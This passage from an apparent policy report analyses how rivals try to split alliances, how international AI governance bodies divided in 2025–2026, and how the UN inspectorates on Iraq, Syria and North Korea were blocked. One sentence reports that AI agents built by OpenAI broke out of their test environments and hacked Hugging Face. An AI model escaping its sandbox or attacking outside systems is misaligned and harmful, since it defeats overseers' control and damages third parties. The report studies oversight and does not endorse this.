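| China and Australia, 2016–2021 | Subversion, then coercion | Australia formed a new security partnership with the United States and Britain | Failure that strengthened the alliance |
| China and the Philippines, 2016–2021 | Rewards and coercion together | The Philippines moved to end an agreement on visiting American troops, then restored it | Mixed |

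In the one clear success, Russia offered Turkey political support and air defences, which Turkey's allies had been slow to give. When part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in July 2016, Vladimir Putin telephoned President Erdoğan the next day to condemn it, while Western governments criticised the arrests that followed. Turkey had wanted better air defences for years, and in 2015 the United States had announced that it would withdraw its Patriot missile units from the country. Russia sold Turkey two batteries of its S-400 system for $2.5 billion. The United States offered Patriots instead, but Erdoğan insisted that the Russian deal was done.

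Wallsh and colleagues attribute Russia's success to its ability to deliver what it offered, the value Turkey placed on the offer, and the limited consequences of accepting it. Turkey lost the 100 F-35s it had planned to buy, but it did not have to leave NATO. The split was limited, since Turkey continued to support Ukraine and took a leading part in a NATO exercise in 2021.

China had much to offer South Korea and the Philippines, but not what mattered most to them. South Korea wanted help against North Korea's missiles, and China would not put enough pressure on the North. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile defense system, which China regarded as a threat to its security, China restricted tourism and trade. It forced the South Korean company Lotte to close about 90 percent of its stores in China. The system stayed, and South Korean opinion turned against China.

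President Duterte of the Philippines came to office wanting to separate from the United States, and China promised $24 billion in aid and investment. Yet China kept pressing its claims in waters that the Philippines also claims, even after Duterte gave notice in February 2020 that he would end a troop agreement with the United States. The 180-day notice period gave his government time to reconsider, and that June it suspended the termination, partly because of tensions at sea.

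Subversion failed in Germany and Greece partly because both governments exposed it. In 2016 Russian media and officials spread a false story that migrants had kidnapped and raped a Russian-German girl in Germany. The police soon found that she had been with a friend, and the affair left many Germans more suspicious of Russia.

### How far the six cases can be trusted

Wallsh and colleagues conclude that rewards work better than coercion or subversion. Across their six recent and three historical cases, the only two clear successes were Russia's effort with Turkey and the United States' effort to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union in the 1970s. These were also the only two cases in which the divider ended up relying on rewards.

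But dividers whose rewards fail tend to turn to threats or subversion, and the case then counts against those methods. Russia began with rewards in Germany, as China did in South Korea. If we classify each recent case by the method the divider tried first, and count the Philippines as a case of rewards, rewards had one clear success in four attempts. The early rewards did cause delays, as when South Korea put off talks on the missile system for a year and a half. Still, the comparison cannot settle the argument between Crawford and Izumikawa, because dividers often used coercion on targets that had already resisted gentler methods.

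The measure of reward power also depends partly on hindsight. Wallsh and colleagues rate Russia's reward power in Germany as low because Putin proved unwilling to make peace in Ukraine, but this became clear only as the attempt to split the coalition failed. A fairer test would rate each divider's offer using only what was known before the result.

Even if the six cases had been drawn at random, one clear success would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1 percent to about 64 percent. But the cases were chosen because every target had a defence treaty with the United States, which probably makes those countries harder to detach than most. Some outcomes are also debatable, since the study's summary lists South Korea as a failure while its table of results lists it as mixed.

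Wallsh and colleagues assumed that Russia and China generally want to weaken American alliances, and did not try to prove that each policy had this aim. Russia, for example, may have sold missiles to Turkey partly for the money. They also acknowledged that subversion may succeed more often than anyone can see, because the best-hidden attempts would not appear in a study like theirs.

### Which members of an AI coalition are cheapest to detach?

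The more a member gains from being in a coalition, the more an opponent must offer it to leave. A government that joined an AI inspectorate mainly to please an ally would leave for a small offer. So would one whose own AI companies expect to lose business from inspections, because it might want to leave anyway.

The Turkish case suggests that an opponent could look for members with an old request that their partners have ignored. A government that has asked for years for advanced chips or a large data centre is vulnerable to any country or company that can supply them. Supplying them may cost the opponent far less than they are worth to the government, especially if the opponent was already planning to build a data centre in the region.

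Governments that have not yet joined should be even easier to influence, since an opponent only has to encourage them to wait. It can ask existing members to miss a vote or delay ratification, which a minister can explain at home more easily than a withdrawal. These small favours can be enough to stall a coalition that needs every member.

An opponent may gain more by paying an essential member to leave a coalition than by paying members who would leave for less. A coalition that restricts the supply of AI chips could lose several small members without much harm, but it would struggle without the Netherlands, home of ASML, which dominates the market for the most advanced chip-making machines. An opponent with enough money would probably try to detach the Netherlands first, even at a high price.

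Threats might work better against an AI coalition than they did against American alliances. A military alliance protects its members from the state threatening them, so a threat makes membership more valuable, but an AI inspectorate offers no protection against tariffs. A government facing tariffs because of its AI rules might drop the rules, unless the other members had promised to share the cost or retaliate together.

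### What makes detachment dearer

Spare capacity is the most direct defence, since it raised the price of splitting the coalition from 7 to 14 in the three-member example. An inspectorate could train inspectors from several countries for each task and keep copies of its records and equipment in more than one place. But spare capacity can make leaving more attractive if outsiders share the benefits. Suppose a government that leaves still receives 4 of the 6 as long as the other two carry on. The divider can then pay the first government 3 to leave, but must still pay the second 7 because its departure ends the inspections, so the total falls from 14 to 10. Members should therefore receive some benefits that outsiders don't, such as test results or easier access to chips.

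Partners can also outbid the divider. In the coalition that needs all three members, the other two would each give up to 6 to keep the third. If they can agree on a counter-offer in time, the divider has to pay more than 18 instead of 7. France did something similar in 1905–06 when it bought support for its position on Morocco. But members may pretend to be leaving to get paid, so a coalition should probably deal with serious requests early and avoid rewarding last-minute threats.

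A long notice period for withdrawal gives partners time to make that counter-offer and the departing government time to reconsider, as the Philippines did. It does nothing about members that stay but quietly stop cooperating, so the coalition also needs to set a minimum level of participation and take benefits away from members that fall below it.

Members could also agree to tell each other about any outside offer that depends on how they vote or whether they admit inspectors. They would have to report a data centre investment that the investor would cancel after an unwelcome vote, but not an ordinary one. The rule would not catch unwritten conditions, but it would make a secret deal more embarrassing if it came out and give honest members a way to ask their partners for help before accepting an offer.

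## Have the existing international AI bodies been split?

An oversight body can become divided because outsiders make offers or threats to its members, because a member elects a government with different aims, or because the members disagree. The international AI bodies saw a good deal of division in 2025 and 2026, but most of it seems to have come from a change in American policy or from ordinary disagreement. Only a UN vote in November 2026 closely resembles a wedge strategy, and the evidence for that is mixed.

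### The network of testing institutes

The network's ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency, the United States hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance" that might hamper innovation. The members agreed to pursue safety research and build a shared scientific basis for assessing risks. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages, and learned that small differences in method could affect the results.

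In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Domestic politics is a more likely explanation. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the American and British institutes had both already removed "safety" from their own names. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* listed the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

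All ten members stayed, so this was not a split. There is also no sign that an outsider tried to divide the network. China and Russia, which might have had an interest in weakening it, were never members, and no published evidence links either to the change.

The network also kept working. Its members completed the joint guidance in Seoul, and AISI lists papers by individual institutes on questions the members had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, not just the underlying models. Canada's wrote about which details evaluators should publish or withhold, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and staff are short. The members plan further guidance, especially on AI agents.

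The network's members can easily agree on such matters, however, because their companies lose no sales by it. Agreement would be harder if a joint evaluation found one member's leading model dangerous and the others wanted to publish the result. The members could prepare for this by agreeing now to publish every joint result after a fixed time unless most of them object. They could also make sure several institutes can lead a test, so that an election in one country doesn't stop the work.

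### The UN's scientific panel

American policy changed more visibly at the UN. According to the British newspaper Morning Star, in March 2024 the United States led the first UN resolution on AI, which 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly assessment of existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups.

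The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, though the United States could have asked for a vote. The same morning, the United States asked for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to a UN press release. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Axios, 2025).

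In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. According to the UN summary of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

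The United States also seems to have changed its position on military AI because of a change in policy at home. It supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the reversal to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. Neither vote looks like an attempt to split the members. The United States objected openly and gave much the same reason each time, and there is no published evidence that it offered other members anything to join it.

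There is a reasonable case for the American position. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that representative bodies seeking consensus cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology, and that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions. But these are stronger arguments against a UN regulator than against a panel that only reviews research. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that the new bodies do not aim to enforce a universal approach.

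The G77 group of developing countries, the European Union and China all supported the panel, but their priorities differed. The G77 regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated its demand for a fair part in shaping AI rules. The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue.

Ukraine also supported it, but abstained because of one expert, Andrei Neznamov. Russia had nominated him, and Ukraine considered his links to a Russian state-owned bank a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose him alone. A single list stops members from rejecting experts one by one, but it also gives them no way to challenge a doubtful candidate. Vetting candidates for conflicts of interest before the vote would solve that problem.

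The General Assembly decides by majority, so the panel's 40 experts took their seats despite the American objection. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have kept every seat empty. The experts' terms run until February 2029, and by default they carry on until then. They had a first report ready for the Dialogue in July 2026. In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), they described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the vote could not make the American government cooperate with the panel, and most leading AI companies are American.

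### Disagreement at the Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, finds that the opening positions divided over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, nor did the separate statements by Turkey and Japan.

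Leaving something out of a short statement is weak evidence of opposing it, and the countries don't form clear camps. Japan is a rich democracy and an American ally, and Uruguay had spoken for the G77 only months earlier. This looks like plain disagreement about priorities, and the scholars think the participants could make commitments on access to AI technology.

The Dialogue's legitimacy comes from including all countries, but this also makes it hard for them to agree on more than the lowest common denominator, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues. The first session ended with a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, so countries didn't have to vote on conclusions. The chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which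 will give countries more to disagree about.

### Russia's resolution

The widest division so far came in November 2026 in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution about the panel and the Dialogue, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributes these figures to the UN. Russian media reported 42 abstentions.

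Twelve of the 13 texts approved at that session went to a vote, so holding one was normal, but the number of opponents was unusual. A text on sand and dust storms had three votes against it. A year earlier, the committee had passed a resolution on digital technology for development by 174 votes to 2, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

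The draft was meant to let governments review the two bodies' first year, as the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ explains in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI, calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", and excludes military uses. It also calls for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), so the dispute was not simply the same one as in Geneva.

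The objections were mostly about process. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. The United States said that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote showed that there was no consensus, but a minority can prevent consensus on any text by opposing it.

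Supporters included China, India, Brazil and Egypt, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. But developing countries did not vote as a bloc. Paraguay voted against. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

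The result was what a deliberate attempt to split the panel's supporters would have produced. In February the European Union and the G77 had both backed the panel against American objections, but in November the Europeans sided with the United States against many of those developing countries. Someone planning such a split might well have chosen a text about helping poorer countries, which those countries' governments would find hard to oppose, and attached it to a process that the Europeans would want to defend. Having Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors probably also made it harder for European governments to vote yes.

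Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, denied that Russia had set out to split the consensus and accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions. His denial proves little, but he also said that Russia had removed the most contentious provisions after other states complained of parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue's summary and too much emphasis on open-source technology. A state trying to split the consensus would have less reason to address its opponents' objections, although the same changes could have helped Russia win over undecided states.

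Russia may also have simply wanted credit from developing countries for defending their interests. That would explain the text and the decision to press on to a vote, even if Russia had no plan to weaken the panel. On the present evidence, disagreement and competition for credit adequately explain the vote, though a deliberate attempt to split countries remains possible. If a neutral country introduced nearly the same text, continued European opposition would make the content the more likely reason for their objection, while European support would make Russia's sponsorship the more likely reason.

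A neutral sponsor would be a sensible precaution in any case. Spain and Costa Rica guided the negotiations that created the panel, and a vice-chair of the Second Committee introduced the digital technology text that passed by 174 votes to 2. Both texts differed from Russia's, so the comparison is rough. Members could ask neutral facilitators to draft each yearly review of the panel and the Dialogue, so that if any state offered a rival draft, the others would already have a text they could support.

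The immediate damage is small because the vote did not change the panel's membership and the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The greater danger is that governments will arrive at the second Dialogue still divided into the camps they formed in November.

### Who joined what

Other forums have multiplied at the same time. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 summit with AI executives, the Global Dialogue, two gatherings run by the UN's telecommunication agency and the preparations for China's World AI Conference, all within about six weeks.

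On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, but no Western government. WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe, fair and beneficial.

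In November, France, five other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Forum | Who takes part | Who stayed out or objected | What it does |
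|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Kenya, and the European Union | China and Russia are not members | Agrees on methods for testing AI |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; the Dialogue is open to all states | The United States objects to both, though two Americans sit on the panel | Reviews research; hosts discussion |
| WAICO | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia | More than 160 UN members did not sign | Promotes cooperation and global governance |
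| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Promises testing and incident alerts |

China's new organisation, WAICO, is not necessarily an attack on the UN. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China may want an organisation in which it has more influence, and the United States wants the same from its own partnerships. American diplomats say they support cooperation with "like-minded nations", and Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* concludes that they prefer coalitions and standards they can help to shape.

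American policy also aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* finds that the administration has tried to minimise the role of such bodies rather than lead them. This may conflict with the aim of countering China, which gains influence more easily in a forum that the United States neglects.

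### How competing forums divide their members

Countries can become divided between forums even when none of them intends it. Suppose ten governments share reports of AI accidents in one forum. Any two of them can compare reports, which makes 45 pairs. Then six of them move to a new forum that suits them slightly better. The six form 15 pairs and the remaining four form 6, so 24 of the original 45 pairs are lost, even though every government still belongs to a forum and none was trying to cut off the others.

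Having several forums is hardest on small governments. A ministry with two AI officials cannot send them to every meeting, so it may choose the forum that pays their fares. Once the officials have spent a year on one forum's rules, they have a reason to defend those rules against another's. Forums that compete for members may also demand weaker commitments, since a government that dislikes a strict one can join a looser forum and still tell its voters that it is working on AI safety.

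An opponent of oversight can use all of this by persuading a government to wait and see what another forum produces, which is easier than persuading it to reject inspections. In the climate talks, developed countries used a similar argument to keep a separate item on finance off the agenda, saying that other items already covered it.

### Why several bodies may be safer than one

The United States' behaviour is the best argument for having several bodies. It rejected the UN panel but stayed in the institutes' network. If a single UN organisation had run both the scientific reviews and the work on testing methods, the American objection might have disrupted both. Separate bodies also let a majority that is blocked in one take its proposal to another, as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have done.

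The same few governments matter in most AI forums, so several forums may be gridlocked at once. If each of three forums had a 40 percent chance of gridlock in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, all three would be gridlocked in the same year only about 6 percent of the time. If one quarrel between the United States and China could paralyse all three, that chance would be close to 40 percent.

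The forums also have to be able to replace each other. The institutes' network could take over some of the panel's technical work, but none of the four forums in the table can inspect a data centre, so there is no substitute if talks on an inspectorate fail. Merging the forums would not produce an inspectorate soon either. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunication agency, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. If he is right, competition between forums has so far prevented some coordination but not a binding treaty.

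Countries that belong to more than one forum can restore some of the lost coordination. If two of the four governments left behind in the example also joined the new forum while keeping their old seats, the number of pairs of governments that share a forum would rise from 21 to 33, and those two could pass reports between the two groups. Outside all four forums, the United States and China have already agreed on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. If the forums used the same format for incident reports and test results, a warning from one could be useful in the others even when their members disagreed about everything else.

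## How are inspectors stopped when their findings are unwelcome?

A common format for warnings is useful only while somebody has the authority to investigate. Governments that disliked what inspectors reported have disputed the findings, kept the inspectors out and refused to renew their mandates. Three bodies created by the UN Security Council met this kind of resistance. They investigated banned weapons in Iraq, chemical attacks in Syria and breaches of sanctions on North Korea. All three closed, but each had a successor, so we can see how much the blocking achieved.

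### Iraq and the divided vote of 1997

Iraq had good reason to want UNSCOM's weapons inspectors gone, but their mandate was open-ended, so it could not wait for the mandate to lapse. According to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, Iraq had denied using certain equipment to make chemical weapons, but in May 1997, after UNSCOM investigated, it admitted using some of that equipment to produce the nerve agent VX.

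In June 1997, the Security Council unanimously threatened new measures against Iraqi officials who obstructed inspectors. Iraqi officials blocked or delayed five inspections in September anyway, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Abstains from Iraq Vote*. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to act on its threat, but the resolution it adopted on 23 October only declared a "firm intention" to ban the officials from travelling if the obstruction continued. Even so, only ten members voted for it, while China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained.

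*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the official British inquiry into the Iraq war, recounts that the abstainers argued the terms were unbalanced and unlikely to solve UNSCOM's problems. Britain replied that Iraq had ignored the June warning.

Six days after the vote, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Council that all Americans working for UNSCOM had to leave the country. He also wanted UNSCOM to stop using an American U-2 surveillance plane. Early the next morning, Iraqi officials at an airfield near Baghdad turned back three Americans who had arrived on a UN flight. Over the following week, Iraq refused to let American inspectors into sites and moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring. Somebody also apparently covered or tampered with UNSCOM's cameras.

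The timing suggests that Iraq saw the abstentions as an opportunity, but does not prove it. Aziz may have been reacting to the threatened travel ban, or to a letter of 27 October in which UNSCOM's chairman proposed to discuss Iraq's warheads, VX and biological weapons. Expelling only the Americans looks like an attempt to split the Security Council, because it invited the other members to treat the crisis as a quarrel between Iraq and the United States.

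If that was the plan, it backfired at first. On 12 November all fifteen members voted to impose the travel ban, including the five that had abstained in October. Egypt's delegate said that Iraq's lack of responsiveness had left him no option (United Nations, 1997). Iraq had challenged the UN's right to choose its own inspectors, which even sympathetic governments felt they had to defend. The Council also chose a default that favoured the inspectors. The ban would stay in force without another vote until one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was giving full access.

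The unity did not last. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. In early 1999 American officials acknowledged that intelligence agents had worked under cover among UNSCOM's staff, so Iraq's complaints about spying had some substance.

A year later, on 17 December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The new commission inherited UNSCOM's assets and archives, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the deal as a compromise between the United States and Britain, which insisted that Iraq disarm first, and France and Russia, which wanted to lift the economic sanctions. The sanctions could be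 suspended if Iraq cooperated and made progress for 120 days.

Iraq rejected the offer, and inspectors did not return until November 2002, when an American invasion had become a real possibility. Neither commission could use its mandate to get inspectors into a country that refused to admit them.

### Russia lets the Syria mandate run out

The Security Council voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the treaty that bans such weapons. An OPCW fact-finding mission was already investigating whether attacks had taken place.

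The JIM's mandate needed regular renewal. In 2016 the Council renewed it, but late, and Uruguay's delegate later recalled that six months passed before the JIM was working again. Many of its experienced staff had left in the meantime.

The JIM's mandate was next due for renewal by 17 November 2017. The United States put the renewal to a vote on 24 October, two days before the JIM was to publish a report on attacks in Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read and discuss the report first, and its ambassador said Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. Britain called the proposal a cynical attempt to make the mandate depend on the findings, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The Council refused to wait, and Russia vetoed the renewal. Eleven members voted for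 it, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

When an ally of the main suspect can end an investigation alone, reading the report before deciding on renewal puts pressure on the investigators, who know that an unwelcome conclusion may end their work. This is true even though most organisations normally read a report before extending its writers' contract. The Americans' early vote protected the JIM from that pressure only in theory, because Russia could veto the renewal as easily before the report as after it.

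The report blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and the Syrian government for releasing the nerve agent sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia rejected the finding against its ally and said the JIM needed substantial reform. On 16 November it vetoed another American draft. A rival text that Russia backed got four of the nine votes it needed, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The next day Japan proposed an extension of just 30 days. Russia vetoed that too, and the mandate expired. The American ambassador said Russia had set out to delay and ultimately defeat any attempt to hold the attackers accountable.

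Egypt, which voted for renewal in October, shared Russia's view that the JIM's methods needed improvement and thought investigators should visit the attack sites. Russia could also name a text it would accept. Its veto of the 30-day extension is much harder to explain as a concern about methods, because a month would have given the members time to negotiate the reforms Russia wanted. Russia may have feared that a short extension would weaken its bargaining position, but if it really wanted the JIM to continue, it would have lost little by agreeing to one.

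### How the treaty's members took over

Chemical attacks continued after the JIM closed, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Russia vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to restart the investigations. Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special meeting of the OPCW's member states, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

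The decision needed a two-thirds majority. If only votes for and against counted, 71 of the 106 were enough to pass it, and opponents would have needed 18 more votes against it to block it. In the Security Council, Russia had been able to block a proposal with its own vote alone.

*OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Russia's UN ambassador called attempts to create such an investigation outside the Security Council "illegitimate". The OPCW's members based their decision on the chemical weapons treaty, which makes them responsible for overseeing how parties carry it out. That seems a sound answer, since Syria had joined the treaty in 2013. But opponents could fairly point out that fewer than half of the treaty's parties had voted for the change.

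The new power still needed investigators and money, so its opponents tried again that November. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal, apparently meant to obstruct the new team, lost by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. Opponents also targeted the 2019 budget, as blockers often do, but the members rejected a series of Russian and Iranian amendments and, by 99 votes to 27, approved a budget that paid for 10 to 12 investigators.

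The team began work in June 2019 and issued its first report in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the JIM's mandate expired. By January 2026 it had published five reports on seven attacks. It blamed Syrian government forces for six of them and Islamic State for the other, a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea. Its finding on Douma, one of the six, did not come until January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

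Until December 2024, the team worked from outside Syria because President Assad's government would not let it in. Its fifth report covers the October 2016 chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita. Investigators collected 53 witness statements, simulated more than 40,000 trajectories for the gas cylinder, and considered whether someone had staged the attack. They could examine the cylinder because the OPCW's fact-finding mission had obtained it in April 2017 and kept it. The mission did not depend on the JIM's mandate, so Russia's vetoes had not stopped it from preserving evidence that another team could use years later.

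The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, which injured 35 named people. That standard of proof is weaker than a criminal court's, and the OPCW (2026) stresses that the team is not a court and cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence or formally find a state in breach of the treaty. But the OPCW's members can impose penalties, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

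Access improved only when the Syrian government fell. The new authorities promised full access in February 2025, and in September they gave the team documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of its investigations. The OPCW has been in Damascus continuously since October 2025. By March 2026 its teams had visited eight locations the old government had never declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a team sent in May then found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Investigators could attribute attacks from abroad, but apparently had to be in the country to find hidden weapons.

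The work in Syria also relies on a trust fund of €64 million, given or pledged by 28 governments and the European Union. Many of the donors are American allies. The fund makes the OPCW's missions less vulnerable to disputes over the regular budget, but it also lets Russia argue that Western governments are paying for the findings.

### The panel on North Korea

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, first imposed in 2006, have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them had one. The Council created the panel in 2009 and renewed it every year with no votes against. Each permanent member had an expert on the panel, as did Japan and South Korea.

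The Chinese and Russian experts on the North Korea sanctions panel routinely questioned their colleagues' evidence, which made meetings difficult, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. But Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) found in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* that most states accepted the panel's twenty reports as broadly impartial. Governments used them to tighten customs controls, and companies used them to avoid dealing with sanctions breakers.

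Russia voted to renew the panel in 2022 and 2023, despite its conflict with the West over Ukraine. It then began importing shells and ballistic missiles from North Korea, which the sanctions forbid, and the panel started reporting on those imports.

The next renewal took more than a month of negotiation. China wanted fewer reports, and wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse each one before the Council received it. That committee includes every Council member and decides by consensus, so any member could have vetoed the panel's findings. Russia proposed that the sanctions themselves expire unless the Council renewed them every year. The United States rejected that, but offered to keep the panel's midterm reports confidential and to add a statement that the Council was ready to review the sanctions by April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote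 on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel closed at the end of April.

Russia's ambassador defended vetoing the renewal of the expert panel's mandate by saying the sanctions on North Korea no longer reflected reality, hurt ordinary North Koreans and failed to encourage dialogue. He accused the panel of publishing biased information and relying on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. The American delegate replied that Russia wanted to silence the panel because it had begun to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Malta argued that a dispute about the sanctions was no reason to end independent reporting on whether states obeyed them. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend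 Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the exchange.

Russia had a fair point that, because the sanctions have no end date, the United States can use its veto to keep them in place indefinitely, even if most of the Council wants them lifted. But the annual renewal Russia proposed would have let it end the sanctions alone by vetoing renewal. A review that left the sanctions in force unless the Council changed them would have been a reasonable compromise, and the American draft came close to offering one.

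The evidence of deliberate obstruction is stronger here than in the Syrian case, because the panel was investigating the objector itself. Green and colleagues think Russia designed its proposal to fail, and they report that many diplomats believed it had always intended to use its veto. Russia's complaints were not entirely new, however. Davenport (2024) points out in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that Russia had already tried to narrow the panel's work during the 2023 renewal.

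### A monitoring team outside the UN

The sanctions remained legally binding after the veto, and the sanctions committee still had to oversee them. But without the panel, the committee had to rely on information that Russia and China could dismiss as biased, and either country could block a request for more information. In May 2026 the committee had no chair because Council members had not agreed on who should lead their committees that year.

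Supporters of the panel considered asking the UN General Assembly to create a replacement. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would vote for one, and China objected that it would intrude on the Council's authority. So in October 2024 eleven states set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The eleven are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

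The team's first report, in May 2025, covered the trade that Russia had least wanted the panel to investigate. The team concluded that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second report, that October, covered cybercrime. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from one cryptocurrency exchange.

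In *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, which shows how hard it is to count them from outside.

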